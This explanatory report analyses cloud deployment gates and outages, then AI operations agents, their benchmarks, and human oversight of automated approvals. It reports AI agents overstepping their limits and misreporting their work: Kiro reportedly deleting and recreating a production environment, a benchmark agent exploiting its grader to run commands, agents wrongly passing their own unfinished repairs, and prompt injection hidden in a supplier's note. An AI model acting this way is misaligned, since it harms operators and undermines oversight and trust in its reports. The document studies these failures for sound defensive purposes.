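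The harm spread well beyond the database. AWS could not start new virtual machines normally until 10:37 a.m. AWS says the outage ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began, but its operators did not finish restoring Redshift, a service for analyzing large amounts of data, until 4:05 the next morning.

During the recovery, a health check tested new machines before they had received their network configuration, so they alternately failed and passed. Automation took working load balancers out of service and put them back, which overloaded the health-check system and led to the removal of more capacity. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and the connection errors stopped. Azure's gateway check of September 2026 had the opposite fault and passed machines too early.

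AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It is also limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. A similar limit might have kept some of Facebook's DNS servers visible in 2021, but users still could not have reached the datacenters. AWS attributes neither of its faults to machine learning.

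### Configuration that bypassed the gate

Cloudflare carries and protects internet traffic for other companies' websites. In 2025 it released new software in stages and monitored the health of each stage, but sent many configuration changes to its whole network at once. Two of these changes caused global outages within three weeks of each other.

On November 18, engineers changed a database's permissions. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the database then wrote multiple entries into a "feature file" for Bot Management, a product that uses a machine-learning model to detect automated visitors. Features are the measurements a model uses. The duplicate entries doubled the size of the file, and Cloudflare distributed it to every machine on its network.

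The software that read the file had a fixed limit of 200 features, according to Stas in Ops' *Cloudflare Incident* (2025). An error message reproduced by Willison (2025) shows that the program called `unwrap`, a Rust function that halts the program if an operation has failed. Visitors to customers' websites received error pages from 11:20 UTC. ThousandEyes (2025) found that a significant percentage of the services it monitored were returning errors within minutes. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30 and all services by 17:06.

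The failure occurred in ordinary code that could not load the model's data, not in the model's predictions. The same fault would have occurred with a file unrelated to machine learning. The change began in a database rather than in a new version of Bot Management, so a gate on new versions would not have helped. Only a gate on the resulting file could have stopped it.

On December 5, a control flag (a setting that changes how a program behaves) in Cloudflare's global configuration system caused another outage. A Lua program tried to use an object that did not exist. Cloudflare attributes both outages to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid, and does not connect the second with machine learning.

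By early May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. The main addition is Snapstone, a system that bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it gradually. It monitors health during the rollout and automatically reverses the change if it detects a fault. Teams could already release configuration this way, but it took each team a lot of work and few did it consistently. They can now define almost any unit of configuration, such as a data file or a control flag, and Snapstone releases it through the same staged process.

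Cloudflare also changed how its software responds to bad input. A program should now reject a configuration it cannot read and keep using the previous one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no earlier version, the program either lets traffic through without the feature ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail close"). According to Cloudflare, Bot Management would now fail open, which keeps websites available but lets unwanted bots in. Lorin Hochstein, who studies software incidents, describes this as an unavoidable trade-off between security and availability. Hochstein (2026) explains in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* that a security system designed to block attackers can always end up blocking legitimate users too.

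Some services now run in separate copies for different groups of customers. Workers, the service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network, has one copy that handles only free customers, and each change goes there first. Cloudflare estimates that a change that broke traffic in that copy would affect only a small percentage of free customers before automation reversed it. This limits the harm from a bad change but exposes free customers to it before paying customers.

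Cloudflare expects that the November file would now fail at an early stage, while it affected only a small percentage of traffic. This seems plausible because the defect crashed programs as soon as they loaded the file. Snapstone would be less likely to catch a file that loads correctly but gradually makes the model less accurate, since a staged rollout of configuration misses the same kinds of problems as a staged rollout of software.

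Snapstone also protects only the configuration that teams put into it. Cloudflare writes that internal changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", so some still do. It looks for the dangerous ones by reviewing risks and learning from experience, which may leave a rarely used route ungated until it causes an incident. Hochstein argues that uncommon changes are generally more dangerous because engineers have less practice with them and have invested less in tools for them.

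Cloudflare wrote mandatory engineering rules to keep old mistakes from returning, including one that restricts `unwrap` largely to tests. An AI reviewer checks all code against the rules and sends possible violations to a person. The reviewer can miss faults too, but it examines code before release, so it does not depend on Snapstone's monitoring. The program also included wider emergency access for engineers.

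### Recurring types of failure

These outages fall into five types. The table suggests a test that might have exposed each one beforehand.

| Type | Outages | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost verdict:** the check finds the harm, but the rollout continues | Google, April 2016 | Release a harmless change marked as bad and see whether the rollout stops |
| **Stale verdict:** the result is true when the check runs but false when the system uses it | AWS, 2025 | Add a long delay between the check and the action |
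| **Faulty validator:** the check passes something it should reject | CrowdStrike, 2024; probably Facebook, 2021 | Submit known bad inputs, and run new content in the real program |
| **Wrongly lowered risk rating:** a dangerous change qualifies for weaker checks | Rogers, 2022 | Rate a known dangerous change after a series of successes |
| **Ungated path:** the change reaches production without a staged rollout | Cloudflare, 2025; CrowdStrike, 2024 | List every route by which code, settings and data reach production |

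An operator that measured only the accuracy of its check would miss several of these failures. Google's canary, for instance, would have counted as correct on April 11. To find out how much harm a gate prevents, an operator also has to count the changes that go around it and the stops that have no effect:

share of harmful changes stopped = share that reach the gate × recall × share of stops that take effect

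Suppose 90% of harmful changes reach a deployment gate, the gate flags 95% of those (its recall), and 99% of its stops take effect. The gate then stops about 85% of all harmful changes. Increasing its recall to 99% would raise that share to about 88%, but sending every change through the gate, with recall still at 95%, would raise it to about 94%.

Operators can test the last two terms together by sending a deliberately faulty change along each route to production, as Microsoft did for Azure Front Door in January 2026. They would need to repeat these drills because the safeguards they add are also software. Hochstein lists reliability subsystems as a lasting source of incidents because they make the whole system more complex. In three of these outages, a mechanism meant to protect the service worsened or hid the harm: Google's rerouting of traffic, Facebook's withdrawal of its DNS servers,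 and AWS's removal of load balancers that were still working.

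## What changes when AI agents write changes and run operations?

An operations agent is a large language model connected to tools that read telemetry and, in some products, change the system. The model reads an alert, runs a query, and uses each result to choose the next query until it can name a probable cause and a repair. It then proposes the repair to a person or carries it out. Microsoft presents Brain as the foundation for such agents.

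*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test of AWS DevOps Agent, which gained the ability to make changes on August 25, 2026. A demonstration system had lost a network route. The agent investigated, wrote a plan to restore the route, and waited for approval. After Takayama approved the plan with a button, the agent added the route and the application recovered. The test shows how the agent works, but the fault was prepared and had one clear repair, so the result is not evidence of how well the agent performs.

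### What an agent may do without asking

Azure SRE Agent is named for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes each change to Azure infrastructure and waits for one of the agent's administrators to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* also describes a read-only option for agents that only monitor.

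A new agent starts in Review mode, but this is only a fallback. Each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own mode, which defaults to Autonomous. An operator who keeps that default would apparently get an agent that acts by itself during an incident, although Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents.

Review mode also covers only infrastructure, so the agent can send emails or post messages without approval unless the customer adds further controls. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) counts sent email among the changes that nobody can undo.

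AWS DevOps Agent cannot make changes without a person's approval. AWS's *ApprovalAction* explains that the agent pauses until someone approves or rejects the action. Before August 2026, its tools could open tickets and support cases but not alter resources, according to an older version of its security guide.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | Every infrastructure change in Review mode, none in Autonomous mode | Every change |
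| **Possible actions** | Any command in Azure's command-line tool, within the agent's permissions | Actions on a list that AWS maintains, within the customer's permissions |
| **If the agent lacks permission** | It asks for temporary access | The action fails, even after approval |

After each approval, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation. According to AWS documentation that Takayama quotes, the agent cannot take some actions even if a person approves them, including deleting resources and loosening the limits on its own permissions. These restrictions make the agent less useful. In another of Takayama's tests, the agent proposed reopening network access to a database but could not do it because that action was not on AWS's list of permitted actions.

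Microsoft suggests watching an agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the patterns that people consistently approve. By the formula used earlier for Rogers, 20 successful repairs in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. People may also have approved some repairs that were wrong.

Anyone who can plant false data or instructions in the logs and resource tags an agent reads could also mislead the agent, a risk AWS acknowledges.

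### Does a repair pass through the gate?

A repair is a change and can do harm. An agent that repairs code can send the new version through the ordinary release process. But when it restarts a program, adds a route or alters a setting, it acts directly on the live system. Microsoft's guide to run modes covers approvals and permissions, but describes no canary, control group or bake time for these actions. The person who approves a repair must judge it before seeing the effects that a gate would check.

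Engineers have good reason to skip a long bake time during an outage, because waiting prolongs the harm to customers. A gate designed for ordinary rollouts might also judge repairs poorly. Under its published formulas, Gandalf would count faults from before a repair as vetoes against blaming it, so Gandalf could fail to flag a repair that made the same fault twice as common. If the agent's command never entered the deployment records, Gandalf could not flag it.

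Tian and colleagues provide some evidence that repairs by AI agents can make matters worse. Their benchmark, SRE-Marathon, measures how much user traffic suffers errors or long delays and compares this with a run in which nobody repairs anything. With the language model Kimi K2.5, four of the nine agent methods increased the harm to users by 24% to 51%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four reduced it by 6% to 23%. The figures average runs on only three applications, so chance may explain part of the difference.

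The agent also changes whenever its supplier updates the model or its instructions. According to paddo, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three such changes, one of which had passed several weeks of internal tests. In April 2026, Anthropic promised longer observation periods and gradual rollouts for such changes. An operator that lets an agent repair production systems has the same reason to release each new version of the agent in stages.

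### How often do agents repair a fault?

Early benchmarks used simple definitions of success. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), AIOpsLab (2025) has 48 tasks and accepts a repair if every service is running afterward. ITBench (2025) has 42 reliability scenarios and accepts a repair when the alert clears. An agent could pass either test and still leave damaged data behind.

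Later benchmarks test agents on different tasks and under different conditions. ITBench-AA uses recorded evidence and tests only whether a model can name the fault. *SREGym* (2026) uses live test systems with background noise. SRE-Marathon adds overlapping faults, and Incident-Arena checks whether a repair lasts.

| Benchmark | Date | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | 2026 | Name the fault from recorded evidence (59 tasks) | Below 50% |
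| SREGym | May 2026 | Diagnose and repair faults in a live system (90 tasks) | 72.6% for diagnosis, 78.5% for repair |
| SRE-Marathon | September 2026 | Handle about 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 41.3 out of 100 |
| Incident-Arena | October 2026 | Repair a live application within an hour (20 tasks) | About 64% |

The scores are not comparable, because SRE-Marathon gives credit for partial progress:

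score = 100 × average of (a + ab + abc) ÷ 3

An agent's score for each fault depends on whether it links the right alerts to an incident, names the faulty service and component, and repairs the fault in time. Each criterion is pass or fail, and attempting a forbidden operation halves the score. One agent linked 76.8% of faults to incidents and located none of them, but still scored 25.6.

A set of fixed rules with no language model repaired the most faults, only 2.4%, and had the second-highest score. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but chose to roll back too late, after trying two useless configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected.

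The test conditions were harsh because each fault lasted 4 to 12 minutes, about six were active at once, and an agent had at most 110 seconds each time it ran. Tian and colleagues also did not test the strongest models available in September 2026. One agent handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish in shorter runs with five faults, but none in the full test, though the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

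Incident-Arena gives each agent an hour and includes stronger models. Its test of a repair resembles a deployment gate. After the agent finishes, the benchmark sends traffic to the application for three minutes and measures errors and delays. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair has lasted, protected data is intact, and the agent changed nothing outside its task.

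GPT-6 Astra had the best result, at one of its higher reasoning-effort settings. That result comes from 60 trials, so its margin of error is at least ±12 percentage points. The tasks are also narrow, since 13 of the 20 use the same chat application.

Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but only 966 of those trials passed. In 340 of the failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered. Some agents stopped while a backlog was still clearing, and others left duplicate or inconsistent records that the original fault had created. Another 329 trials failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes after a correct repair.

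An agent that stops too early wrongly passes its own work. Similarly, the servers in the Azure Front Door outage reported success before they had finished processing a configuration. Longer reasoning helped little. Among eight models, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the average cost rose by a factor of 2.3.

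Fu and colleagues cite other results that show a gap between diagnosis and repair. In one study, 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. On live databases, human administrators repaired 93.4% of faults safely, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

In an earlier version of one Incident-Arena task, an agent exploited a flaw to run commands on the machine that graded it. An operator therefore needs to prevent any agent whose changes go through a gate from accessing that gate or its settings.

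### Twice the changes, twice the false passes

Even where people still run operations, coding agents affect deployment gates by increasing the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been added to the main code).

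At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, and about 90% of them carried its label for AI-written code. After accounting for company-wide trends, He and colleagues attribute a gain of roughly 1.5 times per developer to AI. They regard this as an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

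The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Defects that a careful reviewer would once have caught are therefore more likely to reach the deployment gate.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He et al. did not measure production incidents, and engineers may not have found some of the defects yet.

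Figures from other companies are less certain. According to paddo, Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the hosting company Vercel, said in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million deployments a day, up from under 3% six months earlier. These include previews, which developers use to inspect a change before release, so there are fewer production rollouts. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 engineering leaders, and 78% reported more production incidents traceable to AI-written code, but the survey did not link individual changes to later failures.

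If the share of harmful changes and the gate's recall stay constant, doubling the number of changes doubles the number of false passes. The table extends the earlier example of 109,500 changes a year, of which 2% are harmful.

| Volume | Changes a year | False passes at 95% recall | Recall needed to stay at about 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 109,500 | 110 | 95% |
| 2 times | 219,000 | 219 | 97.5% |
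| 3.1 times | 339,450 | 339 | 98.4% |

False stops and the work of investigating them also double. At twice the volume, the company could also avoid the increase in false passes if AI tools cut the share of harmful changes from 2% to 1%.

Recall may fall as the number of changes grows, because there is less time to test each one. If the team in the earlier canary example went from 20 releases a day to 40, each canary would have 36 minutes instead of 72. With the same traffic, a canary could still reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.13%, but no longer a rise to 0.12%.

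The team could run several canaries at once or combine several changes in one release, but either would make it harder to tell which change caused a fault.

### The Kiro incident

In December 2025, an AWS service that customers use to track their cloud costs stopped working in one region. A Financial Times report, which Reuters summarized on February 20, 2026, cited people familiar with the matter who said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

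Amazon calls the event a brief interruption caused by "user error", not AI. It attributes the problem to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also says that the event affected only Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

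The accounts also differ on a second incident. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* repeats the Financial Times' claim that Kiro had already caused an incident that did not affect customers. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In the Financial Times' later report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if the incident was internal.

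The two sides disagree mainly about which cause of the December event matters. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of press coverage, reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. If so, Amazon is right that the access controls failed, and an engineer or an ordinary script with the same access could also have deleted the environment. But the harm required both the broad permissions and a poor decision, and Amazon's statement does not mention Kiro or explain the decision to delete a working environment.

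A deployment gate might not have helped. It can pause or reverse a gradual rollout, but a deletion takes effect at once, and the environment may take hours to rebuild.

### When the author and the checker share errors

A company may use one language model to write a change and the same or a similar model to review it. If the change reflects a wrong assumption about how a service behaves, the reviewing model may approve it because similar training data produced the same error in both models. Tests that the first model writes could rest on the same assumption. CrowdStrike's validator, which did not involve AI, had a comparable weakness because it checked new patterns against an incorrect definition.

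An AI reviewer's record on human-written code could be a poor guide to its performance on AI-written code, because it may share more misunderstandings with an AI author. As an invented example, suppose the reviewer misses 5% of ordinary defects but 50% of those that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the author. If such misunderstandings cause 2% of the defects in human-written code, the reviewer misses about 6% of all defects in that code. If they cause 20% of the defects in code from a similar model, it misses 14%. The company could measure the real rates.

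Gates that measure live services are less exposed to this problem. Gandalf counts faults and Meta's Service Health Checker compares measurements with thresholds, so neither has to interpret the code. The risk returns if an agent writes the health checks for its own change, or if a language model decides whether the telemetry looks healthy.

AWS describes Kiro and DevOps Agent as "layered coverage" for feature flags, the settings that turn parts of a program on or off. If a developer bypasses Kiro, DevOps Agent can still detect a missing flag before deployment. The second check helps less when both tools assess the same change incorrectly.

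None of the benchmarks above measures how often a model that writes a change and a model that checks it make the same errors. He and colleagues did not compare the defects that human and AI reviewers missed. Fu and colleagues come closest. They had several strong language models judge whether agents had cheated, and the models agreed poorly in some cases, but they were not judging deployments.

An operator could measure how much the models that write and check changes share errors by collecting harmful changes from several models and from people, then having each checking model review them all. If a checker misses a larger share of the changes from its own model family than of equally difficult changes from other sources, it shares errors with that family. The collection would have to include harmful changes that customers or later incidents exposed, not only those the checker caught.

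## When do people correct the automation, and when do they not?

Engineers sometimes overrule a gate that is right. Li and colleagues describe a case at Azure in which a team was updating the Compute Resource Provider (CRP), a control-plane service that handles customers' requests for virtual machines. Failures then appeared in another component, the Fabric Controller, and Gandalf issued a "no-go" in the canary regions. The CRP team replied that, in its experience, such failures had nothing to do with its rollouts. The release manager asked to bypass the verdict, and the rollout continued.

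When the update reached the pilot regions, Gandalf issued another "no-go" for the same reason. This time the team investigated more deeply and found a regression, a defect the new version had introduced. By the time customers in the pilot regions reported related problems, engineers had already deployed a fix, and the defect never reached the rest of production.

The team's first reaction was understandable. Release managers tend to ignore faults in other teams' components, and Gandalf raises most of its false alarms in the staging and canary environments, where there is more background noise. The stop in the pilot regions was much stronger evidence. Suppose the team had thought there was a 30% chance that the canary stop was right. A real defect would probably cause the same failures in the pilot regions, say 90% of the time, while an unrelated fault might turn up there 5% of the time. After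 the pilot stop, the chance of a real defect is:

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 89%

These probabilities are invented, and the result would be lower if something else, such as a Fabric Controller update, was spreading through the same regions. Li and colleagues present the case as a success for Gandalf, but they do not report how often engineers bypassed it or how often they were right to do so.

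### Automation bias and complacency

The opposite error is to accept a wrong approval. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Complacency means monitoring the automation too little. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice. A release manager who continues a rollout because Gandalf returns a "go" decision, despite a suspicious graph, shows automation bias, while one who never opens the graph because no ticket has arrived is complacent.

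Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people monitor reliable machines badly. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, and drew on earlier experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor it well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

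Bainbridge also argued that automation erodes the skills people need to correct it. Before Gandalf, Azure engineers diagnosed an alert by writing queries for several data sources and searching individual servers for traces of the fault. Gandalf's web pages now assemble much of this evidence. An engineer who has only used those pages may find it harder to recognize when the pages are wrong. Someone taking over also needs to know the current situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer woken at night by an alert has to judge a paused rollout without that preparation.

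*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency mainly when people had several tasks competing for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. The review also found automation bias in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. On-call engineers usually have other work, so the finding about competing tasks fits them well. Bainbridge's half-hour limit matters less for them, because few engineers watch a rollout continuously, but her question about who checks the alarm applies to a deployment gate.

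More recent evidence is less consistent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews studies of AI systems that explain their output. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent.

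Release engineers are experts with a stake in the result, so they may be less prone to automation bias than the participants in many experiments. But these studies mostly gave people a recommendation to assess. An engineer whose rollout passes a gate may receive nothing to assess, so the survey's results give little reason to expect that the engineer would catch the gate's mistake.

### Experiments on people who supervise AI

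People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with members of the public. Everyone made an identification, received advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

The CRP team was in a similar position, since it already had an explanation for the failures when Gandalf's output contradicted that explanation. The experiment is less informative about wrong approvals. A release manager often has no independent opinion of a change before the gate passes it, and the experiment did not test whether people miss a problem the AI does not report.

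Effort also affects whether people correct a machine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. Labeling data is very different from running a cloud, but an engineer who doubts a "go" faces the same problem on a larger scale, since challenging it means finding evidence and delaying colleagues when accepting it would take no work.

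Two experiments tested people's approval of actions by AI agents. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each judged six harmful and six harmless requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the reviewer can detect the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

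The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 20, which saw different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
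| The same facts, organized to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the benefit of organizing those facts is uncertain. After adjustment, reviewers' approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organized display than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues had not preregistered their analysis. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each display.

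Approving software changes is difficult for a similar reason: a change can be harmless alone and harmful in combination with earlier ones. But half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, a much higher share than in a real rollout pipeline. Suppose reviewers with the best display had the same error rates on 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful. They would approve about 5 of the harmful changes and refuse about 139 of the harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten refusals would be wrong. Reviewers who saw so few harmful changes would probably become less strict and miss more of them.

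Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, such as spending money or deleting files. Seven went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action let through about 40% of these. When a model reviewed the actions instead, about 46% got through.

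Another group set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They let through about 60% of the excessive actions, although they answered only 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked. Fewer prompts alone therefore did not make people more careful. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

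Cloud engineers know far more about their systems than these volunteers knew about the agent's tools, so the percentages do not apply to them, but they may share the tendency to approve a plausible request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, many of them from software work, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code inside the script to run. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often approval fails, because people seldom report an approval that worked.

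### Why people catch wrong stops more often than wrong passes

A team has a strong reason to show that a stop verdict is wrong, because it interrupts work that somebody wants to finish. But even a careful engineer has little reason to examine a pass, since it allows what the team already wants to do. The table shows how people might discover each kind of human error.

| What the person does | Result | How people find out |
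|---|---|---|
| Obeys a wrong stop | A harmless change waits | The team investigates and finds no defect |
| Overrides a right stop | A harmful change continues | The gate may stop the change again at the next stage |
| Accepts a wrong pass | A harmful change continues | Customers complain, or engineers trace a later incident to the change |

Gandalf kept monitoring after it was bypassed in the canary regions, so the CRP team got another chance. Gandalf's slow layer may also correct a wrong pass, but only if the telemetry records the fault.

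### How engineers came to depend on Gandalf's approval

Experienced engineers at Azure were often skeptical of Gandalf when their teams adopted it. According to Li and colleagues, they began to trust it after it detected complex failures that experts had missed, and then required their teams to investigate every "no-go" carefully. Many teams also barred rollouts from continuing to the next region without Gandalf's approval.

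This rule makes it harder to dismiss a stop the way the CRP team did. It also makes a "go" necessary, and a busy release manager may start to treat it as sufficient and skip other checks.

The engineers came to trust Gandalf mainly by investigating its stops. Nearly all of its control-plane stops were right, so engineers have good reason to take a stop seriously, but this is little evidence that its approvals are right. An engineer who rightly trusts a "no-go" decision can therefore come to trust a "go" decision too, without noticing that the evidence for it is much weaker.

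Engineers still looked at Gandalf's web pages, which received hundreds of visits a day and several thousand during a large rollout. With more than 300 rollouts a day, there may have been only a few visits per rollout on an ordinary day. Li and colleagues do not say how many of these visits were about rollouts that Gandalf had approved.

*ARGUS* (2026), a paper about an AI tool that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many servers), found a similar growth of trust in interviews with six practitioners. None trusted the tool unconditionally. All said they wanted to see a record of correct output before allowing it to do more, and they generally preferred to start it with read-only access. Six people are too few to show how common this attitude is, but their work is closer to cloud operations than that of the participants in the experiments.

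In one reported case, a job failed and a diagnostic tool correctly showed that Kubernetes could not download the program it needed. An automatic cleanup rule in AWS had deleted the program, but the tool had no access to AWS and could not detect this. A practitioner who judged the tool by whether its statements were true would have counted this as a success, even though the diagnosis left out the cause.

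### How false alarms wear down oversight

People can also lose so much trust in alarms that they ignore correct ones. Alert fatigue means that people pay less attention to alarms after receiving too many, especially false ones. KL and colleagues consider a check that often raises false alarms worse than no check, because its owner learns to ignore it.

At Meta, some of these false alarms came from thresholds so tight that ordinary variation crossed them. Others came from groups of machines too small to give a stable measurement, or from unreliable behavior in other services, which the team receiving the alarm could not fix. Engineers stopped investigating. They also asked for checks to be deleted, and KL and colleagues attribute these requests to on-call work from which the engineers learned nothing.

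An engineer who ignores a noisy check may be acting reasonably. Suppose a check fires 20 times a month and 19 of the alarms are false. If each investigation takes an hour, finding the one real fault takes 20 hours, while guessing "false alarm" without looking is right 95% of the time. But once the engineer stops looking, nobody finds out which alarm was real or whether the check has improved. Before Meta's improvement program, about one in eight of its failing verdicts was false. That average does not seem high enough to make people stop investigating, so the false alarms were probably concentrated in certain checks.

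False alarms also make a bad override more likely. In the CRP case, the team cited its past experience with similar failures. Li and colleagues warn that developers who waste time on false alarms will distrust later verdicts, including correct ones.

### What can a reviewer know in the time available?

A person who approves a gate's decision often cannot check it. Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions an impossible task. In Bainbridge's account, a computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person and take more factors into account, so no operator can verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the decision seems acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

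A person who reviews Gandalf's verdict sees only a summary of the data, so careful reading will not reveal a fault that the summary omits. The reviewer could query the raw data, but this takes time. In the earlier example, the gate approved about 107,000 changes a year, of which about 110, or one in every thousand, were harmful. Reviewing each approval for 39 seconds, the median time with the full log in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, would take about 1,160 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 53,500 hours, or about 30 full-time jobs.

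People are more useful when they have information that the gate lacks. The practitioner who discovered the AWS cleanup rule, for example, had information missing from the tool's data. Azure's engineers put such knowledge into Gandalf's fault weights, so the system could apply it to every later rollout.

### Does a second approval help?

A second reviewer, like a second automated check, helps less when it makes the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each miss 32.5% of harmful changes and their errors are independent, about 11% of harmful changes would get past both. Real pairs would usually do worse because they see the same summary, share assumptions about the service, and may each expect the other to have looked carefully.

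In the CRP case, for example, the release manager was in effect a second reviewer of the team's claim that the failures were unrelated, but accepted it and asked to bypass the stop. The new evidence came from Gandalf's verdict in the pilot regions. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias also affects teams, which is another reason not to assume that a second signature is an independent check.

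Azure's experience before Gandalf offers only indirect evidence. Rollouts became much faster after Gandalf replaced most of the emails and approvals. But Li and colleagues do not report how many harmful changes the approvals had caught, so it is unclear whether Azure lost any protection by reducing them.

A second reviewer can plausibly catch some faults that tests miss, such as a change that works as written but conflicts with another team's plans. None of these studies measures how often this happens with production changes. A company could find out by having second reviewers record their verdicts before seeing the gate's result or the first reviewer's opinion, then counting the harmful changes that only they caught.

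## How should human oversight of a gate be designed?

People notice a wrongly stopped change sooner than a wrongly approved one, so a gate's owners should make changes easy to stop and limit the harm any one approval can do. No provider appears to have published a study comparing gates with and without particular oversight rules, so the case for such rules rests on individual incidents, experiments with reviewers and arithmetic.

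### Let the gate stop a rollout, but limit each approval

A gate should be able to pause a rollout without asking anyone. A wrong pause delays a harmless change, but waiting for a person lets a harmful one spread. If p is the chance that the change is harmful, a pause is worthwhile when:

p × cost of continuing > (1 − p) × cost of a needless delay

If another hour of a harmful rollout would do 50 times as much damage as an hour of needless delay, the gate should pause whenever the chance of harm is above about 2%, long before an engineer could be sure the rollout was harmful. Cloudflare already releases its software this way. A new version handles employees' traffic first, then a growing share of customers' traffic, and an anomaly at any stage can trigger an automatic rollback.

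Rollback is a bigger step than a pause. KL and colleagues say it causes little disruption at Meta because the system reverses only the part being released. But if a new version has already converted stored data into a format the old version cannot read, an automatic rollback could cause a second fault. In such cases, the gate should pause the release and call an engineer.

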